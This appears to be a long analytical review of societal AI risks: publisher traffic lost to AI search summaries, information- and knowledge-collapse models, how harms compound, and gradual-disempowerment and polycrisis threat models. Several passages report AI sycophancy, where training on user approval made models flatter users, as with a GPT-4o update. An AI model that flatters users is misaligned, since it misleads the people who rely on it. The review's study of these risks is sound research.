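| The risk persists however well aligned the model is | Congested bureaucracy, epistemic flood, power concentration | They come from low cost and large scale |
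| Alignment methods cause the risk | Belief homogenization, belief reinforcement, normative centralization | Training narrows answers, rewards agreement and builds in the developer's values |
| Better alignment would reduce the risk | Unauditable authority | Models could give more faithful explanations |

Congestion mostly fits its place in the table, because even a perfectly honest model can help a million people write to the same office. But a model could also tell someone that officials are more likely to read a two-page letter than a 4,000-page one, or that a court will probably dismiss their claim. Good advice of this kind would remove some of the load, though not the part that comes from sound claims. A model that discouraged sound claims to reduce the court's workload would be failing its user.

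Belief reinforcement fits the division less well. Training on users' approval can make a model sycophantic, as happened with GPT-4o, so an alignment method is part of the cause. But the draft also says less sycophantic training would reduce the risk, which would put it in the last row too. The division mixes a risk's cause with its remedy, and the two can differ. Even an effective change to training may not last if customers prefer flattery, as they did when Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues let people choose among three chatbots.

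### The case for cheaper participation

Much of what institutions experience as overload comes from people gaining access to them. Georgetown Law objects to describing self-represented litigants as a "burden" and points out that, in Shah and Levy's own data, these litigants now lose less often and settle slightly more often than before ChatGPT. Cohen-Sasson found no higher win rate for complaints with signs of AI writing, so it isn't clear that AI explains the improvement. Sherman reports in *Rising Pro Se Filings Push Federal Courts to Examine Case Management* that some federal judges also oppose restrictions and want courts to adapt how they manage cases instead.

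In science, researchers who write in a second language are among those who gain most from AI. Kusumegi and colleagues estimate that adopting AI was associated with a 43% to 89% increase in output among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, compared with 24% to 46% among those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. They warn that this gain could be lost if editors stop trusting good prose and start relying on authors' reputations instead.

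AI can also help institutions read public comments. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that agencies use it to group comments by issue and record how they answered each objection. Agencies could count form letters as a sign of public concern without treating each one as separate evidence. In the example of 1,000 comments, this might save most of the extra 127 hours. The Yale Journal on Regulation cautions that an agency could complete every required step this way and still miss the purpose of asking the public, for instance if officials learned nothing from the comments.

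A more ambitious proposal would change what people submit. Enríquez and colleagues argue for AI-assisted deliberation, in which people discuss an issue and reconsider their views while AI does work that would otherwise need trained staff. Citizens' assemblies usually have only 50 to 200 members. AI could include many more people by prompting them to reflect, summarizing what they say and moderating their discussions, but would not draw conclusions for them. In one experiment they cite, suggestions for rephrasing messages improved political conversations without changing participants' positions on the policy. In another, a chatbot that asked people to explain their own arguments made extreme positions less common.

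These results come from carefully designed settings, and Enríquez and colleagues don't claim that the methods already work reliably elsewhere. Summarizing is a particular weakness. In research the paper cites, language models' summaries underrepresented minority views and changed with the order of the comments.

Some designs also make flooding harder. On platforms such as Pol.is, participants vote on one another's short statements, so a long or polished submission has no advantage, though fake accounts could still distort the vote. Arbuzov and colleagues apply a similar idea to peer review. In their system, each submitted paper comes with a reader who ranks summaries of other papers. In their simulation, the system took little more than half the expert hours and selected good papers more accurately, if the readers judged about as well as today's reviewers.

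Choosing participants at random prevents anyone from gaining influence by submitting more. In 2024, after fake advertisements impersonating public figures spread on social media, Taiwan brought together 447 randomly chosen citizens in 44 online rooms, and an AI system combined their proposals the same day. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report that a law followed with support from several parties, and that impersonation ads fell by 94% within a year. The law made platforms liable for such ads, and it might have had the same effect if officials had drafted it alone. The assembly's contribution is clearer in the choice of remedy, because its members preferred rules for platforms and advertisers to content moderation.

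## Incentives in the market for information

Citizens and officials rely on people who find things out, such as a reporter who sits through a council meeting. Reporting is expensive, but anyone can copy the result for almost nothing. Someone who reads about the meeting on another website learns what the council decided without paying the newspaper that sent the reporter. Economists therefore treat information as a public good, which any number of people can use and which is hard to withhold from those who don't pay. Markets usually produce too little of such goods.

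Readers also can't judge a story before they have read it, and often can't tell afterward whether it was true. Checking is a public good too. If it costs $200 to check a claim and the answer is worth $1 to each of 1,000 readers, the check is worth doing, but no single reader would pay for it.

*The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem* (Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet, 2025) describes advertising as "a peculiar, but workable, solution" to the problem of paying for news. Reporting attracted readers, and advertisers paid to reach them. This arrangement works only if readers visit the publisher. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz identified a similar problem in financial markets in 1980. They argued that if prices already reflected all available information, nobody would have a reason to pay for collecting it (Fortune, 2026).

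AI makes it much cheaper to summarize existing information and to produce plausible text. It does less to reduce the cost of original reporting, such as sending someone to a council meeting. AI could make checking easier or harder, because it can help readers detect falsehoods and help others disguise them. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet presume that it currently helps more with disguising falsehoods than with detecting them, but they call this an open question.

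### Answers that replace visits

In May 2024, Google began showing US users AI Overviews, which are AI-written summaries above the usual links, by default. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) tested the effect of these summaries on 1,065 US participants, who used a browser extension for up to two weeks in January and February 2026. The extension hid the summaries from some participants. Overviews appeared on about 42% of searches. On those searches, people who saw them averaged 0.38 clicks on ordinary results, compared with 0.61 for people whose extension hid them.

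In their revised analysis, Agarwal and Sen estimate the loss of clicks at 39.8% and the increase in searches without any click at 34.5%. If other searches attract clicks at the same rate, outside websites lost about 17% of all their clicks. Google's advertisers did not share in this loss, because clicks on sponsored links did not change.

Participants also reported no difference in search quality or in how easily they found information. Radsch (2026) concludes in *No Cure Without Evidence?* that the summaries give users nothing. That slightly overstates the finding, since a survey at the end of two weeks could easily miss a few seconds saved on each search. But Lazuk (2026) reports in *Examining New Research* that a second experiment, by Wang, Gleason and colleagues, also found fewer referrals and no better user experience.

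The measured effect on Wikipedia is much smaller. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared about 500,000 English articles with the same articles in German and French, whose readers mostly lived where overviews were not yet the default. From May to December 2024, search visits to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German articles and 4.82% relative to the French, or about 100 million visits a month.

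The two results are compatible because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If overviews appeared on roughly a third of the relevant searches and each reduced clicks by 40%, the loss among those readers alone would produce the Wikipedia result. Other events that affected only English readers could also have influenced the Wikipedia comparison, but it covers far more people than the experiment.

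Links inside the summaries do little to make up for the lost visits. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) followed the browsing of 900 US adults for a month and found that people clicked a cited source in about 1% of visits to an overview. Google's conversational AI Mode may divert more traffic. In a field trial described in *Studie* (Dobler, 2026), using only AI Mode for a week lowered the click rate to websites by 18.8 percentage points.

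Publishers report very different traffic losses. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, told the UK competition regulator that click-through rates fell by as much as 89% in 2025 (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*). A survey of premium publishers cited in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that visits from Google over eight weeks in mid-2025 fell by a median of 10% from a year earlier. The median is a better guide to the industry than one company's worst case.

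AI is also only one cause of these losses. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and that the company then cut 21% of its staff. That period began two years before AI Overviews appeared.

Some sources benefit from AI summaries. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study in which comments on Reddit increased after exposure to AI Overviews, perhaps because the summaries link to Reddit so often. Earlier news aggregators also helped publishers, who lost visits when Google News became unavailable in Spain. But people have less reason to click through from a complete answer than from an aggregator's headline.

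### How lost visits can shrink the supply

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet model what happens when publishers lose visits. Society has a stock of truthful information, Q, which becomes outdated at a steady rate. Producers replenish it, and they earn money only from the time people spend with them directly. If intermediaries such as AI systems take a share λ of people's time, the flow of new information is

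new information = [(1 − λ) × value ÷ cost]^(1/(ε − σ))

Here ε determines how quickly costs rise with output, and σ determines how quickly consumers lose interest as more information appears. The ratio of value to cost depends on Q, and is low both when people know almost nothing, since reporters have little to build on, and when there is little left to find out.

With the numbers Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet use for their graphs, raising λ from 20% to 40% lowers the long-run stock by about 19%. Once λ passes about 50%, output can't replace what becomes outdated and the stock falls to zero, which they call "information collapse". The numbers are illustrative, so the 50% threshold is not a forecast. It also can't be compared with UCLA Anderson Review's figure that up to 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click, because many of those searches would never have earned a publisher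 anything.

In the model, AI also gives each person access to more of what society knows, so people could be better informed even if the total stock of knowledge shrinks somewhat. Which effect is larger depends on parameter values that nobody has measured.

### Text that is cheaper to write than to check

People who generate false articles don't pay for the hours editors spend checking them, so that cost gives them no reason to produce fewer. This is the economic cause of the flood of false information that public institutions face.

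Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet add lies to their model by assuming that some consumers can always recognize them and the rest never can. If both groups value information equally, producers publish no lies as long as

share of consumers who recognize lies + cost of a lie as a fraction of the cost of a truth > 1

A fairly small change in the cost of lies can have a large effect on how much new information is false. Suppose 60% of consumers recognize lies, and a lie costs half as much to produce as a truth. The sum of these two figures is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, so only truthful information appears. If AI cuts the cost of a lie to 30% of the cost of a truth, the sum falls to 0.9, and lies make up 59% of new information when σ is 0.5.

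The model probably exaggerates the danger because the producers in it have no reputation to lose. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet acknowledge this and cite a field experiment on concern about AI-generated misinformation. That concern lowered trust in news overall but increased demand for the most trusted outlets, so honest publishers might gain readers as false content spreads.

The amount of synthetic text is also unclear. The 9% figure that Marchal and colleagues cite covers only US news articles, and the share across the whole web could be very different. The figure also doesn't measure how much of the AI-written text is false. Even accurate synthetic text can add to the work of checking, since readers have to find out whether five similar articles rest on five sources or one.

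### Competition for approval and attention

AI companies can easily observe whether people liked an answer and came back, but not whether the answer was right. This gives them a reason to improve whatever looks like quality. Sycophancy is one possible result, although research from July 2026 found that market forces do little to worsen the distortion it causes.

Citations can also make an answer look more reliable than it is. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) reports that references significantly increased people's trust in AI search results. In an analysis of 2.8 million search results from 2024 and 2025, AI answers cited fewer high-credibility sources and more low-credibility ones than traditional search did. If people trust an answer because it has references but rarely open them, a company loses little by citing a weak source.

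The same analysis found that AI answers varied less than traditional results in every category of information. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet suggest that this may reduce polarization, because AI systems currently give most people a similar and fairly neutral summary, whereas social media platforms attract attention partly by showing different people different things that will enrage them.

Competition among AI companies could make the loss of sources worse. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet point out that a monopolist would have some reason to keep publishers in business, because its own product would suffer without them. A company with many rivals might not limit its use of publishers' work, since the others could deplete the same sources anyway.

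### The knowledge-collapse model

Much useful information comes from people who aren't paid for it. When programmers ask and answer questions on the website Stack Overflow, anyone with the same problem can later read the solution. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) summarizes research which found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable platforms, in the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Kallel and El Louadi caution that some of the discussion may have moved to private chats and company wikis, where the public can't use it.

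Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model how such a decline could feed on itself. Each person has to make a decision, such as how to invest, that requires general knowledge (how bonds work) and knowledge of their own situation (when they will need the money). The model assumes that:

- knowledge of one's own situation has no value without general knowledge;
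- studying improves both, but people consider only their own benefit, not what they add to the general knowledge that others use;
- AI gives advice about a person's situation and adds nothing to general knowledge;
- general knowledge gradually becomes outdated.

If X is the precision of general knowledge and e is each person's effort, then in the next period

1 ÷ X′ = 1 ÷ (X + ke) + s

Here k combines how much each person's effort reveals with how many people share the results, and s measures how fast the world changes. When AI advice improves, people gain less from studying, so their effort e falls, and general knowledge X falls with it. That decline makes studying even less worthwhile, because the two kinds of knowledge are useful only together.

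Whether this process ends in collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, meaning how strongly people cut back when studying is less rewarding. The critical value is 4, at which a 10% drop in the reward for extra effort reduces effort by about 34%. When knowledge, X, is small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X², while the effort people choose is proportional to X raised to half the elasticity. If knowledge halves, the effort needed falls to a quarter. With an elasticity of 2, actual effort only halves, so knowledge can recover. With an elasticity of 6, actual effort falls to an eighth, so knowledge continues to decline.

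Below the critical value, more accurate AI lowers general knowledge but doesn't leave it stuck at zero. Above it, a society that starts with too little general knowledge loses all of it, and if AI is accurate enough, this happens whatever the starting level. In both cases, under a technical condition, long-run welfare first rises with the AI's accuracy and then falls. Kallel and El Louadi stress that this differs from the popular summary that more accurate AI is always worse.

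They also object that nobody has measured the elasticity on which the result depends. Professional standards could keep it low, since doctors must study for years regardless of the tools they have. People may also spend the time they save on other work that adds to public knowledge. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model's cohorts are identical and never overlap, so no older generation is present to pass on what it knows.

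The assumption that AI adds no general knowledge is too strong for fields such as protein design, where AI already helps scientists make discoveries. In an extension of the model in which AI generates some knowledge, the worst outcome is a low level of knowledge instead of none. The original assumption is more plausible for local or recent facts that people have to collect.

### The three layers of zero-click AI

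Ozturkcan (2026), in *Zero-click AI epistemic injustice and the governance of digital knowledge infrastructures*, connects lost visits to questions of credit and power. "Zero-click AI" means a system that writes an answer from several sources, encourages people to read it without leaving the platform, and doesn't show the sources prominently. A search page that quotes one source word for word under a visible link doesn't count. The account has three layers, which overlap in practice:

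| Layer | What happens | What people lose | Proposed reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform design | An answer appears without prominent sources | Authors lose credit, and readers can't tell whose claims they are reading | Links to at least three sources, with author, outlet and year |
| Knowledge commons | The answer draws on people's work and competes with it | Authors lose income and influence | Payment in proportion to use |
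| Governance | The company sets the rules for ranking and revenue in private | Small outlets and minority languages lose visibility, with no way to object | Public audits of the range of sources |

Ozturkcan argues that harm reliably follows when all three conditions in the second column hold, but doesn't claim that it is inevitable. A company could obey copyright law and still do this kind of harm, for example by presenting doctors' health advice as its own. Ozturkcan's argument is philosophical and includes no estimate of how often the conditions occur together.

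Displaying authors' names more prominently might restore their credit without restoring much of their income. AI Overviews already contain links, but these accounted for only about 8% of all clicks in Agarwal and Sen's experiment.

### What the remedies would cost

Several governments are considering whether publishers should be able to keep their work out of AI answers. A US judge declined to order this in September 2025, noting that no publisher had testified, but Radsch reports that authorities in the EU, the UK, Brazil and India are now examining Google's AI search. A publisher that opts out may still lose visits, because Google can write the summary from other sources. It also gives up any clicks it would have received from the summary. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) describes one site that measured this loss by opting out, though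 the site may have gained some visits through its ordinary listings. If most good publishers opted out together, they would have more bargaining power, but the public would get worse answers.

Payment addresses the loss of income more directly, and Stiglitz argues that AI companies should have to pay for the material they take. If each visit were worth 2 cents, an invented figure, the 0.23 clicks lost on each search with an overview would come to $4.60 per 1,000 overviews. Dividing that sum among the sources is the harder problem. Payment per citation is simple but would reward publishers for writing whatever AI systems tend to cite. Individual licenses can reflect what a publisher's work is worth, but Agarwal and Sen warn that small publishers lack the power to negotiate them and that all publishers could become dependent on Google. Neither kind of payment gives publishers the chance to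 turn visitors into subscribers.

Paying producers also wouldn't necessarily improve quality. In Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model, the share of lies doesn't depend on λ, so restoring producers' income increases true and false information in the same proportion. Changing that share requires making lies more expensive, for instance through legal liability, or easier to recognize.

Provenance records, which show where content came from and how it has changed, could help readers recognize reliable content. Marchal and colleagues include them in their proposals for trustworthy AI. But a record of origin doesn't show that a claim is true, and people who publish falsehoods can simply leave it out. Honest publishers would then pay for the labeling, and readers would have to notice when a label is missing. Detailed records could also get in the way of someone who needs urgent health advice or has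 difficulty reading. Ozturkcan suggests short links that readers can open for details.

Moving the AI overview below the ordinary results might be cheaper, and it might restore many visits to websites, because the loss of clicks in Agarwal and Sen's experiment was concentrated where the overview came first. Google would bear most of the cost if people came to prefer a rival that put the answer at the top.

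According to the MIT Stone Center, the best policy in the knowledge-collapse model is a temporary moratorium on agentic AI, to let public knowledge recover, followed by a permanent cap on the AI's accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi consider this politically infeasible. The cap would also require doctors and patients to accept advice that developers had deliberately made worse, and the case for it depends on an elasticity nobody has measured.

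In the model, better sharing of what people learn always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely. For example, an AI company could ask users who had solved a difficult programming problem for permission to publish the solution. Someone would have to remove private details and check that the solution worked, and the company would be paying for knowledge that its competitors could use for free.

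## How the harms reinforce one another

When people don't open the sources behind an AI summary, publishers may fund less reporting. A taxonomy would classify the unread sources as over-reliance and the lost reporting as damage to the information ecosystem, without recording that the first contributed to the second.

*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) proposes a unifying framework for harms like these. It names persuasion, cognitive offloading and feedback loops as the main ways AI could damage people's collective ability to form accurate beliefs, and argues that the three "likely amplify one another". That last claim needs separate evidence, because showing that each mechanism exists doesn't show that it strengthens the others.

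Yang and colleagues think feedback loops already cause homogenization, but they treat fragmentation only as a possibility. They also think offloading to AI differs in kind from offloading to earlier tools, which people who compare chatbots with calculators would dispute. Their remedies cover system design, institutions, incentives and the way people interact with AI. If the mechanisms amplify one another, one remedy could weaken several of them. For example, a less sycophantic model might sway its users less, and those users might give more honest ratings for training the next version.

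### Six links among three mechanisms

Each of the three mechanisms can affect the other two, which makes six possible links. The evidence for each link is partial because researchers designed most of the relevant studies to answer other questions.

| Link | How it could work | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion to offloading | People hand more of their thinking to a system that flatters or impresses them | Experiments on what people say they will do; conjecture about lasting habits |
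| Offloading to persuasion | People who stop judging for themselves are easier to sway | Experiments on a related behavior |
| Persuasion to feedback loops | People repeat what AI told them, and developers train on it | Experiment for the first step; conjecture for the second |
| Feedback loops to persuasion | Training on users' approval rewards influence | Experiment with simulated users; observation of one product |
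| Offloading to feedback loops | People use AI for work that was supposed to supply human data | Observation |
| Feedback loops to offloading | Shared knowledge declines, so learning for oneself pays less | Mathematical theory |

In the sycophancy experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, people who received flattering replies said they were more likely to use the AI again. This is only weak evidence that persuasion leads to offloading, since people can use a chatbot often and still think for themselves. Human-like design might have a similar effect, but Freire and colleagues conclude that no one has yet shown that it causes sustained offloading. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) describes an extreme possibility, a system that its makers present as a model of the user's mind. If it kept predicting burnout or relapse, users might come to believe its predictions over their own experience.

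The closest evidence for the reverse link is in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026). In five experiments, 3,132 people faced difficult questions that they could always decline to answer. The researchers constructed the questions so that the AI's advice was wrong. When AI was available, hardly anyone declined, whether they had asked for the advice or it appeared automatically. People with AI were right about a third as often as people without it, yet nearly twice as confident. Rewarding accuracy and penalizing mistakes made people with AI more willing to decline, but still far less willing than people without it.

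People who lose the habit of saying "I don't know" may be easier to mislead, because doubt protects against persuasion. But Marcoccia and colleagues didn't test whether their participants became easier to persuade of anything else. Freire and colleagues also cite a study by Gerlich in which frequent users of AI tools did worse on critical thinking, with offloading as a statistical link between the two, though this association can't establish which came first. Experience with chatbots may instead make some people harder to sway, since the people in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment who seldom used AI seemed to discount its flattery least.

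A single offloaded belief can also change the beliefs around it, which Guingrich and colleagues call network-level offloading. These changes can then affect how someone judges later arguments. For example, someone who takes a chatbot's word that a newspaper is unreliable may ignore that newspaper's corrections.

The link from feedback loops to persuasion has the best support, because Williams and Carroll created the loop experimentally by training models on simulated users' approval. The sycophantic GPT-4o update is weaker evidence, but it comes from a real product.

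Experiments have tested only half of the opposite link. Glickman and Sharot's network shifted people's judgments, but they didn't retrain it on those judgments. A position paper by He et al. argues that hidden influences in AI development could have dangerous results once social dynamics amplify them, and that early action might reverse this. An experiment with retraining could test that hypothesis.

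Offloading can enter a feedback loop when the people paid to label training data pass the work to AI models. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, point to research on annotators who do this. Suppose a developer has three people label each item and takes the majority answer, so that individual mistakes cancel out. If two of the three paste in the same chatbot's answer, that answer becomes the label whatever the third person decides, even though the developer paid for human judgment.

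The claim that feedback loops encourage further offloading rests mostly on the knowledge-collapse model. Homogenization might also encourage offloading, though nobody seems to have tested this. Someone who checks a chatbot's claim against a web page written with the same chatbot will find that the two agree, and may decide that checking is a waste of time.

All six links could also spread improvements. An accurate algorithm made Glickman and Sharot's participants more accurate, and more accurate people would produce better training data. *AI for epistemics* argues that feedback loops could make collective reasoning much better or much worse, and suggests tools that trace the evidence behind a claim or collect the best arguments on each side. Yang and colleagues agree that AI could greatly improve how people reason together, but don't expect this to happen by default. Proving that the links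 exist would therefore not show that they lead to decline.

### Why separate losses don't add up

Harms compound when together they cause more damage than the sum of what each would cause alone. In symbols, for two harms A and B:

interaction = loss from A and B together − loss from A alone − loss from B alone

Adding separate estimates of the harms gives the right total if the interaction is zero, too low a total if it is positive, and too high a total if it is negative.

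Suppose people ask a chatbot 1,000 questions and it gives 50 false answers. Users catch 80% of these and believe the other ten. Then a propaganda campaign plants false web pages, which doubles the number of false answers. If users also become less careful and catch only 40%, they believe 60 false answers.

| Situation | False answers | Share caught | False answers believed | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
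| Before | 50 | 80% | 10 | |
| Campaign only | 100 | 80% | 20 | 10 |
| Less checking only | 50 | 40% | 30 | 20 |
| Both | 100 | 40% | 60 | 50 |

A team that studied only propaganda would report 10 extra false beliefs, and a team that studied only over-reliance would report 20. Adding the two results gives 30, but the real increase is 50, so the interaction between the two harms accounts for the other 20.

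The benefits of the remedies can't simply be added together either. When both problems exist, stopping the campaign prevents 30 false beliefs and restoring the old level of checking prevents 40. If the team behind each remedy claimed its full benefit, the claims would total 70, although the two problems together caused only 50 false beliefs. A government comparing the remedies would need to know which it would adopt first.

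In this interaction, one problem doubles the number of false beliefs and the other triples it, so together they multiply it by six. Someone who knew that the effects multiply could calculate the total from the separate estimates, but for most societal harms nobody knows whether to multiply the estimates, add them or combine them in some other way.

Interactions can also reduce harm. If a newspaper exposed the campaign and users went back to catching 80% of false answers, they would believe 20 of them, an increase of only ten. The interaction would be −20. Something similar may already happen with news, if worry about AI-generated misinformation sends readers to the outlets they trust most.

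Losses may also overlap. If one chatbot misleads 30% of a town about a vaccine and another independently misleads 40%, together they mislead 58%, not 70%, because 12% of the town is misled by both.

A different problem arises when many applications use the same underlying model. Kolt and colleagues warn that the applications' failures may then be correlated, which averages can hide. Suppose ten agencies each have a 1% chance of a serious AI failure in a given year. The expected number of failures is 0.1 whether they use ten models or one. If the ten models fail independently, the chance that all of them fail in the same year is effectively zero (0.01¹⁰), whereas with one shared model that always fails everywhere at once, it is 1%. Ten simultaneous failures would probably do more damage than ten separate ones, since no agency could take over another's work.

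An experiment can measure the interaction between two factors by comparing four groups. For example, people could use a neutral or a sycophantic chatbot, with or without having to give their own view before it answers. But with equal groups, the estimate of the interaction is half as precise as the estimate of either factor's average effect, so matching that precision takes four times as many people. The number of pairs to test also grows quickly, from three for three mechanisms to 276 for the 24 subdomains of the MIT taxonomy.

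The number of interactions also depends on how a taxonomy divides the harms. Singh's *Epistemic Destabilization* also describes three interacting mechanisms, but one of them is "epistemic inflation", the production of more claims than can be checked, which Yang and colleagues don't list as a main mechanism. A taxonomy with a single category for "false beliefs from chatbots" would count all 50 extra beliefs together and hide the interaction between propaganda and careless checking.

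### Frameworks of wider scope

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply the idea of mutual reinforcement to the economy, culture and the state. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. These systems have served human interests because they needed people to take part in them.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in most roles, including work, decision-making, art and companionship.
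3. Organizations that keep people in those roles lose out to ones that don't.
4. The systems then have less reason to serve people, and controls such as voting and consumer choice weaken.
5. Each loss makes the others harder to reverse. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion, which helps it replace more.

Kulveit and colleagues think humans could permanently lose their influence through this process, even if no AI system seeks power and nobody misuses one. They count that loss as an existential catastrophe.

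Much of Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on the first step, since they argue that human participation is the *only* reason these systems have stayed aligned with people's interests. States already spend a great deal on retired people, who no longer work, but this is not a clear counterexample because retired people vote and have children who work. Laws and moral norms might protect people who have no economic power, though Kulveit and colleagues would reply that AI will change norms as well.

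*Cognitive Digital Twins* argues that individual over-reliance can grow into gradual disempowerment as people and institutions delegate their thinking to AI systems. *Sociopolitical Risks of AI* objects that Kulveit and colleagues focus on the relationship between humans and AI instead of the institutions through which societies govern themselves. The objection is only partly fair, because the state is one of the three systems they examine. But a framework at that scale is of little help to an agency whose comment process is failing while the rest of the state works normally.

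In 2025, Atoosa Kasirzadeh proposed an account of accumulative risk in which many harms, each survivable on its own, wear down a society's resilience until it collapses under a shock it would once have absorbed. Kasirzadeh's example scenario, as summarized in Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), combines manipulation, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance and lost trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights. This account differs from gradual disempowerment mainly in how the damage builds up, since a society could keep people in every important job and still become fragile.

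*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) gives the most explicit account of how harms interact. A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. The model consists of three claims: that AI will cause several distinct harms, that together they will do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone, and that the total damage will be catastrophic.

For the second claim, Bales doesn't examine every pair of harms. The argument relies on a more general mechanism, in which some harms weaken society's ability to deal with the rest. This could happen in four ways:

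- Unemployment and inequality cause unrest, which weakens the state.
- Responding to one harm uses up money, staff and attention that others also require.
- Wealth protects elites from the damage, so the people with the most power have less reason to act.
- Disinformation and rapid change make it harder to agree on what is wrong.

The COVID-19 pandemic is a clear precedent for the second, since at its peaks it left Britain's health services with little spare capacity for anything else. Yang and colleagues' framework fits best under the fourth, because they suggest that humanity's ability to handle any serious risk may depend on how well its institutions can still establish the truth.

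Bales adds that harms may reinforce one another over several cycles, and that such loops are most worrying when the effect fades slowly. Suppose a harm causes one unit of damage, and each cycle adds a fixed fraction of what the previous cycle added. If the fraction is half, the total approaches two units. At 90% it approaches ten, and at 100% or more it has no limit. A researcher who observed only the first cycle would see 0.5 units of additional damage at half and 0.9 at 90%, and could easily miss how different the totals will be.

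Bales's model assumes that no single group dominates the world, that change stays slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI agent pursues its goals without limit. Bales acknowledges that interactions can also reduce harm, for example when a dramatic accident leads to careful regulation, but sets these cases aside to explore how things might go badly wrong. This is a reasonable way to describe a danger, but it can't show how likely the danger is.

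### Tracing a pathway step by step

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to analyze accidents that involve several failures, including those at nuclear plants and in spacecraft. The method breaks an accident into a sequence of events and estimates how likely each one is. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) turns it into a workbook for developers, evaluators and regulators. Assessors list a system's capabilities, knowledge and opportunities to act, then trace how each might lead to harm in society. They place likelihood and severity in broad bands, often orders of magnitude apart, and record the assumptions behind every estimate.

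Broad probability bands reflect uncertainty about each step in a pathway, but the uncertainty grows with every step. If a pathway has four steps, and each has a probability between 10% and 50% given that the earlier ones have happened, the probability of the whole pathway is anywhere from 0.01% to about 6%. Each estimate must account for the earlier steps because they can change the probability of later ones. For example, an over-reliant hospital might have a 10% chance of missing an AI error in a normal week but a 60% chance during a cyberattack that has already exhausted its staff.

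The method is also harder to apply to AI than to power plants. Engineers can test a plant's pumps and valves separately, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the problem to assessing a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use a similar approach without probabilities. They require separate evidence for each step in a pathway, because evidence for one step doesn't automatically support the others. They divide permanent disempowerment into the transfer of authority to AI, the erosion of people's real influence, the loss of any realistic way to restore that influence, and the permanent result.

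Delegation establishes only the first of these steps. People may still have the right to overrule a system, the option of replacing it, and institutions that can change the arrangement. For instance, replacement was still possible when President Trump ordered the US government to stop using Anthropic. A good way to monitor gradual disempowerment would therefore be to track whether people still have these options, perhaps by having an agency work without its AI supplier for a week each year.

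Pathways also have to include remedies, since fixing one problem can worsen another. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) describes how explanations of AI decisions, which developers add to reduce opacity and let people check a system's reasoning, can increase over-reliance. A busy doctor who gets a long explanation with every recommendation may be too tired to read them and start accepting the recommendations automatically.

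Ahmed and colleagues also describe "invisible compensatory labor", in which workers sort out misunderstandings and fill gaps so that AI-assisted work doesn't break down. This labor limits harm but also hides it, because errors that workers quietly correct never become incidents. If an organization then cuts those workers because its AI appears reliable, it loses that protection against harm. The protection could also disappear without layoffs if the workers gradually lost the skills they use to spot errors.

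Another way to contain harm is to limit the connections through which it spreads. Kolt and colleagues give the example of power cuts that take down the internet, which then causes more power cuts. They expect AI systems with few connections to other systems to pose less severe risks. They also argue for acting early, as with a pandemic, because measures that would stop a problem from spreading may do little once it has spread. If regulators act early, though, they will sometimes restrict systems that would never have caused serious harm.

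### The case against gradual scenarios

Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh describe societies that slide toward disaster without much of a fight. In both accounts, feedback only makes things worse. Jedlička wants scenarios to include the ways people interpret, resist and redirect new technology, and sets out several of them:

- **Interpretation.** People act on what they believe is happening. A solvent bank can fail because its customers think it will, and a warning about AI can lead to measures that prevent what it predicts.
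- **Organized resistance.** English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did so in the 1830s. Recently, Hollywood writers went on strike for rules on AI. Many workers at risk today are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize.
- **Different institutions.** The EU, China and the United States regulate AI differently, which makes a uniform worldwide process unlikely.
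- **Reactance.** People who feel that someone is taking away their freedom to choose often push back, though others may grow attached to AI systems and defend them.

Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point when the expectation of very advanced AI changes society enough to redirect AI's development, possibly before such AI exists. Public awareness of AI risks is growing, though it may not lead to effective action. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) presented gradual disempowerment to a general audience and quoted a researcher who called it "a civilization-scale problem".

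Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They ask whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it, and answer "Not necessarily", because companies that gain from replacing people can use their growing wealth against any opposition. Their reply has some historical support, since Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived.

The reply also implies a testable prediction. Strikes work because employers need the strikers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, workers whose tasks AI can do should win less from strikes than similar workers whose tasks it can't, and the difference should grow as AI improves. The dispute is then largely about timing, because resistance might fail unless it begins while people are still needed, when it could secure laws that outlast their bargaining power.

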